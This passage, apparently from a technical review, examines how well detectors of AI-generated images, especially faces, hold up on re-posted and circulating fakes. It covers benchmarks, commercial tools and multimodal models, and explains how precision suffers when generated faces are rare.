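The gains can't be added up, because each test started with the other choices already at good settings. Training data mattered most. Part of that gain could come from familiarity with the sort of AI art people post on Twitter, one of the four platforms in the test. Familiarity can't explain all of it, since DMID's AUC also rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on a laboratory collection. The number of pictures mattered much less than their source. RINE reached 0.979 with 400,000 generated images and 800,000 fewer pictures in total than the set that gave it 0.982.

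The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the last row suggests. RINE reached only 0.90 with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, even though OpenCLIP was trained on 2 billion images and DINOv2 on 142 million.

The neighbouring-pixel detector never scored above 0.80. Its slightly worse result with textured crops than with centre crops is doubtful, because the published figures for centre crops are identical to those for textured crops with a different training set.

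Konstantinidou and colleagues report only rankings for ITW-SM, so their results do not establish a false positive rate. Verified accounts also probably post more professional photographs than ordinary users do, so a rate measured on their photographs might not apply to those of ordinary users.

### The same picture over several months

A picture that spreads online exists in hundreds of slightly different copies. In *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, Karageorgiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024) collected such copies to test whether later ones are harder to detect as AI-generated.

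1. They chose four generated images that had spread widely and that fact-checkers had debunked. One was a satirical picture of the Pope, and the others purported to show events of the Israel-Hamas war.
2. A reverse image search through Google's Fact Check Tools gave them 3,070 web addresses, sorted by date, over three to ten months per picture.
3. They removed by hand the pages where the picture was not part of the main content, such as those that showed it only in a news feed, which left 2,833.
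4. They grouped addresses that served exactly the same file. This left 955 distinct copies.
5. They separated out memes, collages, screenshots and copies with added text. The remaining 713 "basic" copies could still pass for ordinary camera photographs.

The team scored the copies with 12 existing detectors and compared them with 10,000 photographs from five standard collections. Even without considering age, the results were poor. At a threshold of 0.5, the best balanced accuracy across all copies was 72.8%, and most detectors scored close to 50%. With a threshold that equalised the two error rates, the best was 75.0%.

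To measure the effect of time, the team put each picture's basic copies in date order and compared the earliest 25% with the latest 25%. AUC fell for 10 of the 12 detectors. The average relative drop was 3.2%, or about 2 points.

| Detector | AUC, first quarter | AUC, last quarter | AUC, all basic copies | AUC, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMID | 0.844 | 0.802 | 0.791 | 0.836 |
| DeFake | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.804 | 0.795 |
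| RINE | 0.760 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.771 |
| Neighbouring-pixel detector | 0.587 | 0.578 | 0.419 | 0.584 |
| A 2020 frequency detector | 0.565 | 0.479 | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.616 | 0.597 | 0.579 | 0.613 |

The decline doesn't seem to have been steady. If the real photographs stay the same and the quarters are equally large, the AUC for all copies is the average of the four quarters' AUCs. An overall AUC of 0.579 then means that the middle two quarters averaged about 0.55, lower than in the first or last quarter. Perhaps some late posters went back to a good early file instead of copying the latest one. If so, a copy's age is only a rough guide to how much it has been processed.

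### Using the scores of earlier copies

The last column of the table comes from the team's remedy. A near-duplicate detection program indexes every picture submitted for checking. When a copy from after the first quarter arrives, the program looks for first-quarter copies with a similarity above 0.7. If it finds any, the system uses their average detection score instead of the new copy's own. Otherwise, the system scores the new copy as usual.

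Karageorgiou and colleagues report that retrieval raised detectors' balanced accuracy by an average of 6.7% and AUC by 7.8%, both measured relative to each detector's original score. In absolute terms, average balanced accuracy rose about 3 percentage points, from 54.6% to 57.7%, and AUC rose by a similar amount. Much of this came from the neighbouring-pixel detector, which had relative gains of 38% and 39%. Without it, both average gains are about 2 points. DMID's result is more useful for choosing a detector. Its balanced accuracy rose from 73.6% to 77.6%, roughly what it had achieved on early copies. Retrieval can't do much better than that, because it only supplies the early copies' scores.

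The hundreds of copies came from only four pictures, and results varied between them. DMID's AUC was 0.89 on all copies of the Pope and 0.72 on those of one war image, a far larger difference than the effect of time. The choice of real photographs mattered even more for some detectors. The neighbouring-pixel detector had an AUC of 0.985 against one collection and 0.130 against another. The real photographs had no earlier copies to retrieve, so the experiment couldn't measure how retrieval affects false positives.

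### Later tests on viral pictures

Two later studies followed real pictures as well as generated ones. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* tracked about 1,400 web copies over the 100 days after first posting. Accuracy dropped after one day. From then on, most earlier detectors stayed below 70%, while the paper's own detector, B-Free, averaged about 92%. This supports the finding that early copies are easier to classify, but suggests that the advantage lasts hours rather than months. It also shows that better training can improve accuracy far more than retrieval did in the 2024 study.

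For *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected 9,646 copies of 87 real and 75 generated pictures, including some from both earlier studies. They used six detectors to compare several ways of choosing among the copies. The figures are balanced accuracy.

| What gets scored | Average of six detectors | B-Free |
|---|---|---|
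| One random copy | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| All copies, plain average | 63.0% | 80.1% |
| The earliest copy | 67.3% | 79.6% |
| The copy with the best estimated quality | 66.1% | 84.9% |
| All copies, weighted by quality | 70.3% | 86.1% |

The third row appears to confirm the value of early copies, but one set of the published figures may be a copying error. For five of the six detectors, the results for the earliest copy are identical to those for the largest copy, and the results for the ten and twenty earliest copies are identical to those for the ten and twenty largest. Two different ways of ranking copies would hardly ever agree so exactly. The result for image quality doesn't depend on these figures.

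The weighting replaces each copy's raw score l with a corrected one. The team first measured how scores are distributed at each level of image quality q, separately for real pictures (mean μ₀, spread σ₀) and generated ones (mean μ₁, spread σ₁). The corrected score is

l̂ = (l − μ₀)² / 2σ₀² − (l − μ₁)² / 2σ₁² + log(σ₀ / σ₁)

where all four values depend on q. Suppose that sharp copies average −2 if real and +2 if generated, with a spread of 1. A raw score of 1 then becomes 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. If the averages for blurry copies are only −0.5 and +0.5, the same raw score becomes 1.125 − 0.125 = 1. The method adds up the corrected scores and calls the picture generated if the total is positive, so a blurry copy counts for less without being thrown away.

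Guillaro and colleagues acknowledge that the sum treats the copies as independent evidence, which they aren't. Fifty copies of one badly compressed file could therefore produce a wrong result with high confidence.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found in *The Synthetic Media Shift* that detectors did steadily worse on newer images posted on X, as generators improved. A test that mixes old images from old generators with new images from new generators can't separate this effect from the damage that images accumulate as they are re-posted.

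### A re-posting test for faces

The following test would measure the loss directly. The numbers are a suggestion for a small team.

1. Collect 4,000 real faces, with permission, and 2,000 generated ones, 500 from each of four generators. Match their sizes and file formats. Use half of the real faces to set thresholds and the other half to measure false positives, with no person in both halves.
2. Keep the originals as round 0. Post every picture once on each of three platforms from private test accounts, download it, and keep the result as round 1.
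3. Pick one of the three downloads of each picture at random and post it on a randomly chosen platform. Repeat until round 4, and keep every round. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) switches between phones and computers for uploading and downloading, and adds filters, stickers and screenshots, all of which are worth copying.
4. Photograph a few hundred of the pictures from a screen, as a separate branch.
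5. Record the date, platform, app, picture size and JPEG settings for each copy.
6. For every round, set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the real faces reserved for this purpose, and report recall at that threshold. Then report recall and the false positive rate at the round 0 threshold.

Comparing recall at the two thresholds shows whether re-posting has only shifted the scores or has removed the signal. The 2,000 unused real faces serve as a check on the thresholds. If the true false positive rate is 1%, the rate measured on these faces would usually fall between 0.6% and 1.5%. Copies of one picture are not independent, so any margin of error should be based on the number of original pictures rather than the number of copies.

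The test requires about 36,000 uploads, a fifth as many as Dell'Anna and colleagues made. Anyone who can't do that many could start with the 221 gigabytes of already shared face images in the data record *TrueFace* (2022), though the platforms processed those images in 2022 or earlier.

To test retrieval as well, score the round 4 copies alone and then together with their earlier versions, for real and generated faces alike.

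### What is still untested for faces

None of these studies reports how recall on faces alone changes over several rounds of re-posting. TrueFake's face results cover only StyleGAN images that were uploaded once. A quarter of its diffusion prompts are for faces, but the published figures combine those images with images of animals, landscapes and other scenes. Its newest generator is FLUX.1, so the effect of uploading to Facebook or Telegram on portraits made with 2026 image tools is unknown.

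The choice of real faces leaves a bigger gap in the testing. A detector that flags 4% of FFHQ portraits after they are uploaded to Facebook may flag many more selfies that have also been through a beauty filter. Ricker and colleagues did upload images to Twitter as profile pictures, and the AUC of pretrained detectors fell there too, but they tested only one site and uploaded each image only once.

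Retrieval may not help much with fake profiles. Guillaro and colleagues kept only pictures with at least ten copies online, and a face generated for a single account usually has none.

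## Testing on fakes that circulated on the web

Researchers who post their own test images know which ones are fake. If strangers posted the images, someone has to work out whether each one is fake, and the method they use affects which fakes get into the test.

### How the images got their labels

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, and from X posts that other users had marked as suspicious. The team kept only images with photorealistic faces, 1,208 fake and 767 real. An image counts as fake if a model produced or altered any part of it, so the collection mixes generated faces, face swaps and edited photographs, and the published scores don't separate them.

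Seven people labelled the media. They used a reverse image search to find an image's original source, or looked for an article about it by a fact-checking organisation. If neither settled the question, they called the image fake when it had at least three visible signs of AI, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled text. They left out images they couldn't decide on. This probably makes the collection easier to classify than images on the open web, because it would exclude a flawless generated face with no traceable source.

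To test the labels, the team's leader relabelled 269 images. The two labels differed for 9% of them. In each of those cases one label was "unknown", so no image had one "real" label and one "fake" label. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. But two people can agree on a wrong label if a good fake fools them both.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, used 232 images, about 200 of them fake, from a database of political fakes. Each image has a label backed by news organisations or fact-checkers. Political fakes can show crowds or burning flags as well as politicians' faces, so the results are only partly about faces.

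*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from news stories. Language models regularly search news sites, fact-checking sites and social media for disputed images, and human reviewers check the evidence for each one. A false story doesn't prove that its image is fake, because people also attach false captions to genuine photographs. The reviewers accept a disclosure by the creator, an original photograph that shows what someone changed, a generator's visible mark, or a published investigation. The benchmark does not use a detector to choose images.

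*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 100 images picked by hand to be difficult. Most of the fakes are labelled as fake because the tool or research collection they came from is known. The benchmark is more a stress test than a sample of what circulates on the web, but it includes commercial detectors that few other studies name.

| Collection | AI images | Real images | Faces | Main evidence for "fake" |
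|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 1,208 | 767 | All | Source, fact-check or three visible signs |
| Political images of Lin and colleagues | about 200 | about 32 | Some | Reports by news organisations or fact-checkers |
| VendorBench-100 | 79 | 21 | Many | Known tool or research collection |
| WildAIGC-Bench | 600 | 638 | Some, not counted | Disclosure, original photograph, visible mark or investigation |

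### Open-source detectors

Chandra and colleagues ran three open-source image detectors on their collection, using the published weights. The three were the CLIP-based detector of Ojha and colleagues, DistilDIRE (a faster relative of DIRE), and the neighbouring-pixel detector from 2024.

| Detector | AUC on its original test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
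| CLIP with a simple classifier | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99.9% | 99% |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 87% | 83% |
| Neighbouring-pixel detector | 0.98 | 0.53 | 29% | 22% |

AUC fell by an average of 45% relative to the original scores. The detectors could barely tell real from fake, so a new threshold would not have helped. Two of them flagged nearly everything as fake, so their high recall means very little.

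Fine-tuning the image detectors on 60% of the collection raised their average AUC on the rest by only 4.5%. For the neighbouring-pixel detector, the paper reports an AUC after fine-tuning of 0.73 in the main results but 0.55 in the supplement, and only the lower figure is consistent with the 4.5% average increase. According to the paper's text, the best accuracy after fine-tuning was 63%, which the CLIP detector reached by labelling every image fake.

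Chandra and colleagues think there were too few training images, about 1,200. That is plausible, since training on web images helped a lot in the ITW-SM experiments, which used hundreds of thousands of them. The fine-tuned detectors were also 9% less accurate on images with text laid over them. Such images are common on social media but rare in training collections.

Training on faces from many generators doesn't solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues tested twelve academic detectors trained on the AI-Face collection, and the detectors' AUCs on the political images ranged from 0.49 to 0.75. The real photographs in AI-Face may be part of the reason, because they include sharp FFHQ portraits, while most of the political images were at 720p or 480p.

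### Commercial detectors

Eight commercial image models took part in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 test, in the versions available in December 2024. The contracts with the vendors did not allow Chandra and colleagues to say which was which. None reached an accuracy of 90%. The paper names one model as the best in its main results and ranks another first in the supplement:

- One had an AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%. It caught 71% of fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake.
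- The other had an AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 86%. It caught 79% of fakes, with a precision of 97%.

These figures imply false positive rates of about 1% and 4%. All the images show faces, so this is the best available evidence of how commercial tools performed on faces that circulated on the web, though it is two years old and includes face swaps and edits.

BitMind later ran its own detector on the same images. Miyachi and Uys report an AUC of 0.915, slightly above the best commercial figure but within the margin of error. But at a false positive rate of 1%, BitMind's detector caught only 58% of fakes, compared with 71% for the older commercial model at about the same rate. Despite its higher AUC, it would be the worse choice for a site that can tolerate few false accusations.

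Lin and colleagues were able to name the tools they tested in September 2025. About 86% of their images are fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would be about 86% accurate. Only four of the nine commercial tools did better. Several companies advertised accuracy of 98% or more, and four tools scored below 65%.

The number of real photographs that each system flagged can be calculated from the published percentages. The test included so few real photographs that flagging one more raises the false positive rate by about 3 points.

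| System | Fakes missed | Real photographs flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 5.5% | 4 of 32 | 0.958 |
| Is It AI | 12.0% | 0 of 31 | 0.962 |
| AI or Not | 12.0% | 1 of 32 | 0.950 |
| Hive | 18.5% | 1 of 32 | 0.945 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.0% | 1 of 32 | 0.930 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5% | 13 of 32 | 0.655 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the ten multimodal language models in the study, 88.8%, even though it labeled 13 of the 32 real photographs fake. GPT-5 had the best AUC of all, 0.966, but missed 18% of the fakes. These models are all more than a year old.

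Another tool, Incode, is meant for identity checks and rejects pictures with no face or a very small one, so its result is the closest this study has to a face-only result. On the images it accepted, its accuracy was 91.1%, but its AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Incode was designed for phone selfies, which may explain why it couldn't rank political images by how likely they were to be fake.

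In 2026, VendorBench-100 tested five commercial services, seven general multimodal models and 24 open-source detectors. Its fakes include face swaps, talking avatars, stills from generated videos, pictures generated from text and photographs edited on a phone. Of its 100 images, 78 are at most 256 pixels on the longer side. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

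| System | Type | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | commercial | 98.7% | 3 of 21 | 92.2% | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 83.5% | 2 of 21 | 87.0% | 0.890 |
| Gemini | multimodal | 51.9% | 1 of 21 | 73.6% | 0.700 |
| TruthScan | commercial | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 67.7% | 0.923 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | multimodal | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 67.7% | 0.791 |
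| An entry from the NTIRE 2026 face-swap challenge | open-source | 54.4% | 4 of 21 | 67.7% | 0.750 |
| Hive | commercial | 30.4% | 0 of 21 | 65.2% | 0.900 |
| DRCT | open-source | 35.4% | 2 of 21 | 63.0% | 0.866 |

The NTIRE model is a community upload with no paper of its own, and only its name, ntire2026_deepfake, links it to the challenge. The typical open-source detector did much worse, with a median AUC of 0.566. The multimodal model GLM-5.2 was 71% accurate but flagged all 21 real photographs as fake.

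Hive's detection rate depended heavily on the choice of images. Hive caught 81.5% of the political fakes but 30.4% of the fakes in this set, while its AUC fell only from 0.945 to 0.900. Its scores probably shifted below the threshold, perhaps because so many of the images are tiny. Deshmukh and colleagues also applied a threshold of 0.5 to every system, which may not be the one each vendor recommends.

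The sample is too small to rank detectors with similar scores. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of real photographs would still get all 21 right about one time in nine. The 95% confidence interval for Neural Defend's 3 out of 21 runs from about 3% to 36%, so the result doesn't establish whether the tool is usable. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once, calculated no confidence intervals, and describe the collection as a diagnostic test that can't estimate accuracy in the field.

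### 600 fakes from news stories

WildAIGC-Bench, from October 2026, is the largest recent test of this kind. Yu and colleagues compared 24 systems: ten visual detectors, six multimodal models trained to detect fakes, and eight general multimodal models. They showed the general models one image at a time and asked for a verdict of "real" or "fake" with a short reason. The table shows the average for each group and some individual results.

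| System | AI images caught | Photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General multimodal models, average** | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| **Multimodal models trained for detection, average** | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| **Visual detectors, average** | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
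| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| DDA | 37.7% | 8.5% | 64.6% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a Perception Encoder to make their own detector, PE-518. On eight other collections with both real and generated images, its balanced accuracy averaged 95.0%. One of the eight, WildRF, had supplied some of its training images, but the average without WildRF is 94.4%. On the news images, its AUC fell from an average of 0.986 to 0.566, so a different threshold would have recovered little of the lost accuracy. B-Free's AUC fell less, from 0.923 to 0.747.

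At least three quarters of the 24 systems labelled the same 222 AI images as real, 37% of the total. All 24 systems labelled eight of the images as real. The mislabelled images included wholly generated pictures as well as edited ones. For example, 16 systems labelled a generated picture of a fashion model in a desert as real. The clothing company Mango had openly described the picture as AI-made.

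Visual detectors and general models missed different images. Of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors missed, Gemini caught 45. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. Flagging an image when either Gemini or B-Free flags it would catch 73% of the AI images. The false positive rate would be at most 4.7%, even if the two never flagged the same real photograph, so balanced accuracy would be at least 84%. Most pairs of a visual detector and a general model gained less than this or got worse, because their false positives also added up. A site would need to choose its pair on one set of images and test it on another.

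These results have several limits for anyone interested in faces. The collection covers disasters, protests, sport and advertising, and Yu and colleagues don't count the images that show faces. The photographs are mostly professional news pictures, 378 of them from two broadcasters, so the false positive rates are weak evidence about selfies. The term "AI image" also covers photographs that someone enhanced with AI, which a profile site might want to allow.

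The test also didn't include the strongest multimodal models of December 2026, any Claude model, or any commercial detection service. Yu and colleagues turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

### Captions, crops and small edits

For 126 of the AI images, the file that Yu and colleagues found was a screenshot or a post with other material around the picture. They tested each of these twice, once as found and once cropped to the picture itself. (The table above uses the cropped versions.)

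Cropping raised the average recall of visual detectors by 5.0 points. For these detectors, a caption or a row of buttons mainly takes up space. PE-518 caught 13 of the 126 original images, 16 when the surroundings were blurred but the picture stayed the same size, and 18 after cropping. Removing the distraction and enlarging the picture both seem to have helped a little, but the numbers are small.

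Cropping lowered the scores of general multimodal models by 12.8 points on average. GPT-5.6-sol's recall fell from 61.9% to 34.1%, and Gemini's from 77.8% to 60.3%. The loss depended on what the crop removed.

| Removed by cropping | Images | Change in average recall of general models |
|---|---|---|
| A generator's mark or an AI label | 25 | −23.0 points |
| Text about the supposed event | 44 | −10.8 points |
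| Both | 12 | −44.8 points |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 points |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 points |

In one case, GPT-5.6-sol rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture without the watermark. In another, an Instagram caption described two cricketers as being at a final together. The model's response questioned whether both had been there, but when the caption was removed, its response described the lighting and the players' behaviour as convincing.

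It is reasonable to use a watermark or a caption to judge whether a post is true, but profile pictures rarely have either, so the cropped results are the better guide for faces. None of the 638 photographs came with surrounding text, so the test can't measure how often a sensational caption would make a model reject a genuine photograph.

Small edits were even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images and counted a pair as correct only if a system flagged the edit and accepted the original. Gemini did best, with 8 of 20, and PE-518 got none. On 17 of the pairs, most systems accepted both versions. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that someone had submitted as proof of clearing a fire hazard, and no system got that pair right.

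The visual detectors' scores suggest that they found little usable evidence in the images. B-Free scored the edited version higher than the original in 13 of the 20 pairs, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. The same problem can occur with faces. In one example, someone had used AI to sharpen low-resolution footage of a person, which added facial details that weren't in the recording. 23 of the 24 systems classified the result as real.

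### Is detection on the web nearly solved?

Recent scores on older web collections suggest that it is. PE-SMP, for instance, had a balanced accuracy of at least 95.0% on each of four such collections. On WildRF, one of the four, Miyachi and Uys report AUCs of 0.997 to 0.999 for BitMind's detector, which caught 96% to 99% of the generated images at a false positive rate of 1%.

BitMind's detector also did well on images it could not have trained on. Miyachi and Uys tested an April 2026 version on 16,068 images generated more than two months later by participants in the company's competition, who were rewarded for fooling detectors. It flagged 92.3% of them at a threshold of 0.5. The test included no real photographs, but it is decent evidence that new generators alone need not make detection rates collapse.

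Yu and colleagues argue that the older collections contain too few of the difficult fakes that circulate. Their best evidence is that all ten visual detectors did worse on the news images than their averages elsewhere, including on four web collections. BitMind's results also support this. The same version of the detector caught at least 96% of generated images on WildRF at a false positive rate of 1%, but 58% on Deepfake-Eval-2024, so the difference must come from the images.

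How people find the images probably explains much of this. The quickest way to gather AI images with reliable labels is to visit communities and accounts that say they post them. Most of those pictures are entirely generated, often in a recognisable style, and detectors may have been trained on others from the same places. Someone trying to deceive people, however, has reasons to choose a plain, believable picture or to change only a small part of a real one.

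But the harder collections aren't random samples either. People sent pictures to TrueMedia.org when they couldn't tell whether they were real, fact-checkers have little reason to write about an obvious fake, and Deshmukh and colleagues chose difficult images. Recall on these collections is therefore probably lower than on all the AI images people post. The collections also leave out fakes that nobody exposed, which biases recall in the other direction.

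Part of the drop in recall also reflects a different task, because Yu and colleagues compare recall on mostly wholly generated images with recall on a mixture of edited and wholly generated ones. The change in task can't explain the whole drop. For edits alone to account for PE-518's misses, they would have to make up more than three quarters of the 600 images, and the detector would have to catch every wholly generated one.

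Good recent detectors find most of the AI images that people share openly, but they miss many of those used as evidence for a false claim. A fake profile picture is usually wholly generated, like the images in the older collections, but it is meant to pass as an ordinary photograph, like the images used as evidence. The 2024 face collection is the closest match to such pictures, and the best published results on it are between 58% and 71% recall at a false positive rate of about 1%.

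### Famous fakes

Multimodal models have an advantage on circulating fakes that they lack on new faces. Once a fact-checker has debunked a picture, the picture, the explanation and the many online discussions of both can end up in a model's training data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid models in their test may also have benefited from searching the web. Yu and colleagues accept that earlier exposure may have influenced their results.

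It is hard to tell whether a model remembers a picture or is relying on general knowledge of the world. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because the sign had survived the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. It could have learned that from news reports about the fires or from an article about this fake. For a picture of a giant octopus on a beach, the models cited the animal's impossible size and anatomy, which requires no knowledge of the case.

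Neither kind of knowledge helps much with a portrait of an invented person. General models' 15-point lead over visual detectors on news images may therefore shrink or vanish on profile pictures. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six multimodal models on generated faces without reference images. On average, they caught 50.4% of the faces made with Gemini 3, the generator whose faces were hardest to detect. The paper compares this with random chance, but catching half of the fakes is only as bad as guessing if the models also flag half of all real faces. These were laboratory images, so re-posting would probably lower the figure.

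Exposure can't explain why the visual detectors did badly, since any effect would have raised their scores. But it makes the general models' results an upper estimate for fakes nobody has discussed yet. Comparing each model's recall on pictures from before and after its training cutoff would show how large the effect is.

### What a fair test on faces would need

The hardest part is finding generated faces without choosing them for how they look. A random sample would avoid that problem, but at the rate Ricker and colleagues measured on Twitter, a million profile pictures would contain only about 500 generated faces. It would take less work to use accounts that a platform has removed for their behaviour, such as coordinated posting of identical text. Investigators would take every profile picture from those accounts, whether or not it looked suspicious.

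Some of those pictures would be stolen photographs, which a reverse image search can often find. Companies that run image generators could check others for their own invisible watermarks. Pictures whose origin is still unknown should stay in the test as a separate group. Reporting recall twice, once counting all of them as generated and once counting none, would show how much their labels affect the result.

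Tests need to report separate results for wholly generated faces, face swaps and enhanced photographs. They also need to separate faces made by GANs from those made by newer generators, because old StyleGAN portraits could otherwise raise a detector's average score regardless of how well it detects faces from current tools.

The real photographs should come from the same site and the same months as the fakes, with a similar share of screenshots, filters and small files. About 4,000 of them would be enough to measure a false positive rate near 1% fairly closely. The results should include recall at a fixed false positive rate, because AUC alone can make a detector seem more useful than it is. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested existing detectors on 10,000 images from an NTIRE 2026 collection. The best had an AUC of 0.62, but none caught more than 13.5% of fakes at a false positive rate of 5%, or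 more than 3.8% at 1%.

The pictures should be newer than every tested system's training data, and the organisers should keep them private until the test is over, to limit the effect of exposure. Multimodal models should judge each face with and without web search, and with and without the surrounding profile. Commercial services can change at any time, so the organisers should record the date and raw score for every image. With 500 generated faces, a measured recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a detector that catches most of them from one that catches half.

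## Setting the threshold and reviewing flagged faces

Test sets often contain about as many generated images as real ones, but generated faces are rare on a website. Even a small false positive rate can therefore produce more false alarms than detections.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose 0.052% of a million profile pictures are AI-generated, the share found on Twitter in 2023. A detector with 98% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, about what LinkedIn's detector achieved on familiar generators, would find about 510 of the 520 generated pictures. It would also flag about 5,000 of the 999,480 real ones. Precision would therefore be 510 out of roughly 5,500, or 9%.

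In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of pictures that are generated, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. If F falls to 0.01%, the detector wrongly flags only about 100 real pictures and precision rises to 84%. This assumes that recall stays at 98%, although a stricter threshold usually lowers it. Recall matters much less here than false positives: if it fell to 50%, precision would still be 72%.

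The detectors with the best published results on faces that circulated on the web have a recall of 58% to 71% at a false positive rate of about 1%. On the same million pictures, such a detector would find 300 to 370 generated faces and flag about 10,000 real ones, for a precision of 3% to 4%.

A tester would need about 30,000 real photographs, with none flagged, to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 0.01%. The 13,750 real photos in LinkedIn's test would be too few.

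### The Twitter study

Ricker and colleagues show how to reach high precision on a real site, at least for one generator.

1. From 7 to 15 March 2023, they took a random 1% of public tweets and downloaded the authors' profile pictures. This gave them 14,989,385 pictures, leaving out Twitter's default image.
2. A fast face-finding program discarded pictures with no face, or with eyes less than about a tenth of the picture's width apart. That removed 8,535,322 pictures, or 57%.
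3. They trained a classifier on StyleGAN2 faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com and real FFHQ portraits, all uploaded to Twitter and downloaded again. They added pictures from the accounts with the most followers as further real examples.
4. From a random tenth of the collection, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring faces and labelled them by hand. They called 725 fake and 185 real, and were unsure about 90.
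5. They used half of the 910 labelled pictures to choose a threshold and the other half to estimate the error rates.
6. They ran the detector on the whole collection. It flagged 7,723 pictures, or 0.052%.

To label the faces, the team used a tool that searches for the input numbers that make StyleGAN2 reproduce a picture as closely as possible. StyleGAN2 usually reproduces its own faces more closely than real ones. After practising with the tool, one annotator correctly classified 99 of 100 test faces. The tool works only on faces that still have StyleGAN's alignment.

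The chosen threshold was 0.98994, which gave the best balance of precision and recall on the labelled pictures. Most generated faces scored very close to 1, while the scores of real faces among the top 1,000 were more spread out. The lowest score in the top 1,000 was 0.33. At a threshold of 0.33, between 18.5% and 27.5% of the flagged pictures would have been real, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were real.

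Labelling the highest-scoring pictures from a random sample is a good method for other sites too. The labelled pictures include everything in the sample that a threshold above 0.33 would flag, in the proportions found on the site. A test set with equal numbers of real and generated faces can't measure precision on the site directly.

The detector missed 3.03% of the generated faces. It also missed 39 (2.75%) of the 1,420 GAN faces that Yang and colleagues had collected separately. The estimated false discovery rate was 1.4%, which means that about 108 of the 7,723 flagged pictures were real. This gives a false positive rate of about one in 60,000 among the pictures that passed the face filter.

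The 90 unsure pictures make this less certain. The labelled sample should contain about 770 flagged pictures, but only about 710 were labelled real or fake, so the other 60 or so were probably among the unsure ones. If those were all real, the false discovery rate would be nearly 9%. Most of the unsure pictures resembled faces from the website, so the true rate is probably much lower. The estimate of missed faces could also be too low, because nobody labelled pictures that scored below 0.33.

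Eye position and other alignment cues are much less precise on their own. Ricker and colleagues give a false discovery rate of 85.86% for Yang and colleagues' method, which flagged 1,181 of 254,275 pictures. About 1,014 of the flagged pictures were therefore real, so the list was mostly wrong even though the false positives made up only 0.4% of the whole sample. Alignment cues also missed 440 generated faces that the Twitter classifier found, because someone had cropped or moved them.

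The Twitter detector is precise largely because it looks only for StyleGAN2 faces from one website after one platform has processed them. The 0.052% figure therefore leaves out most faces from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and other generators, and the 3% miss rate doesn't apply to them.

### Why ready-made detectors did worse

Before training their own detector, Ricker and colleagues tried three existing ones. The table shows AUCs for StyleGAN2 faces against FFHQ portraits.

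| Detector | Original files | After Twitter | Zoomed in, then Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 detector | 0.947 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| Gragnaniello's detector | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| CLIP with a simple classifier | 0.830 | 0.641 | 0.634 |
| New, trained on faces that had not been on Twitter | – | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| New, trained on faces downloaded from Twitter | – | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |
| New, as above plus popular accounts' pictures | – | 0.9998 | 0.9997 |

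The ready-made detectors most likely struggled because they had learned to rely too much on traces that Twitter's processing weakened. Some difference between real and generated faces survived the processing, since one detector still reached 0.997. An unfamiliar generator can't be the whole explanation, because Gragnaniello's detector ranked the original files perfectly.

Besides training the fourth detector on the right generator, the team had resized its training images to 400 × 400 pixels, the size of Twitter's profile pictures. The detector therefore had to learn traces that survive shrinking. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of image size from that of the generator, but it shows that a detector can do well when its training images match on both, even before its builder has collected any uploads.

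Training on re-downloaded faces still helped. It raised the AUC from 0.997 to 0.9998, which cut the share of pairs of real and generated faces ranked in the wrong order from about 0.3% to 0.02%. That difference hardly matters in a balanced test, but of the 6.45 million Twitter pictures that passed the face filter, 0.3% is about 19,000 and 0.02% is about 1,300.

### How common are generated faces now?

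There seems to be no newer measurement for profile pictures. *Beyond Disinformation*, a review from March 2026, still cites the 0.052% and Yang and colleagues' 0.021% to 0.044%. Ricker and colleagues think the share may have risen since Elon Musk took over Twitter, but they couldn't repeat the study because the site limited data access.

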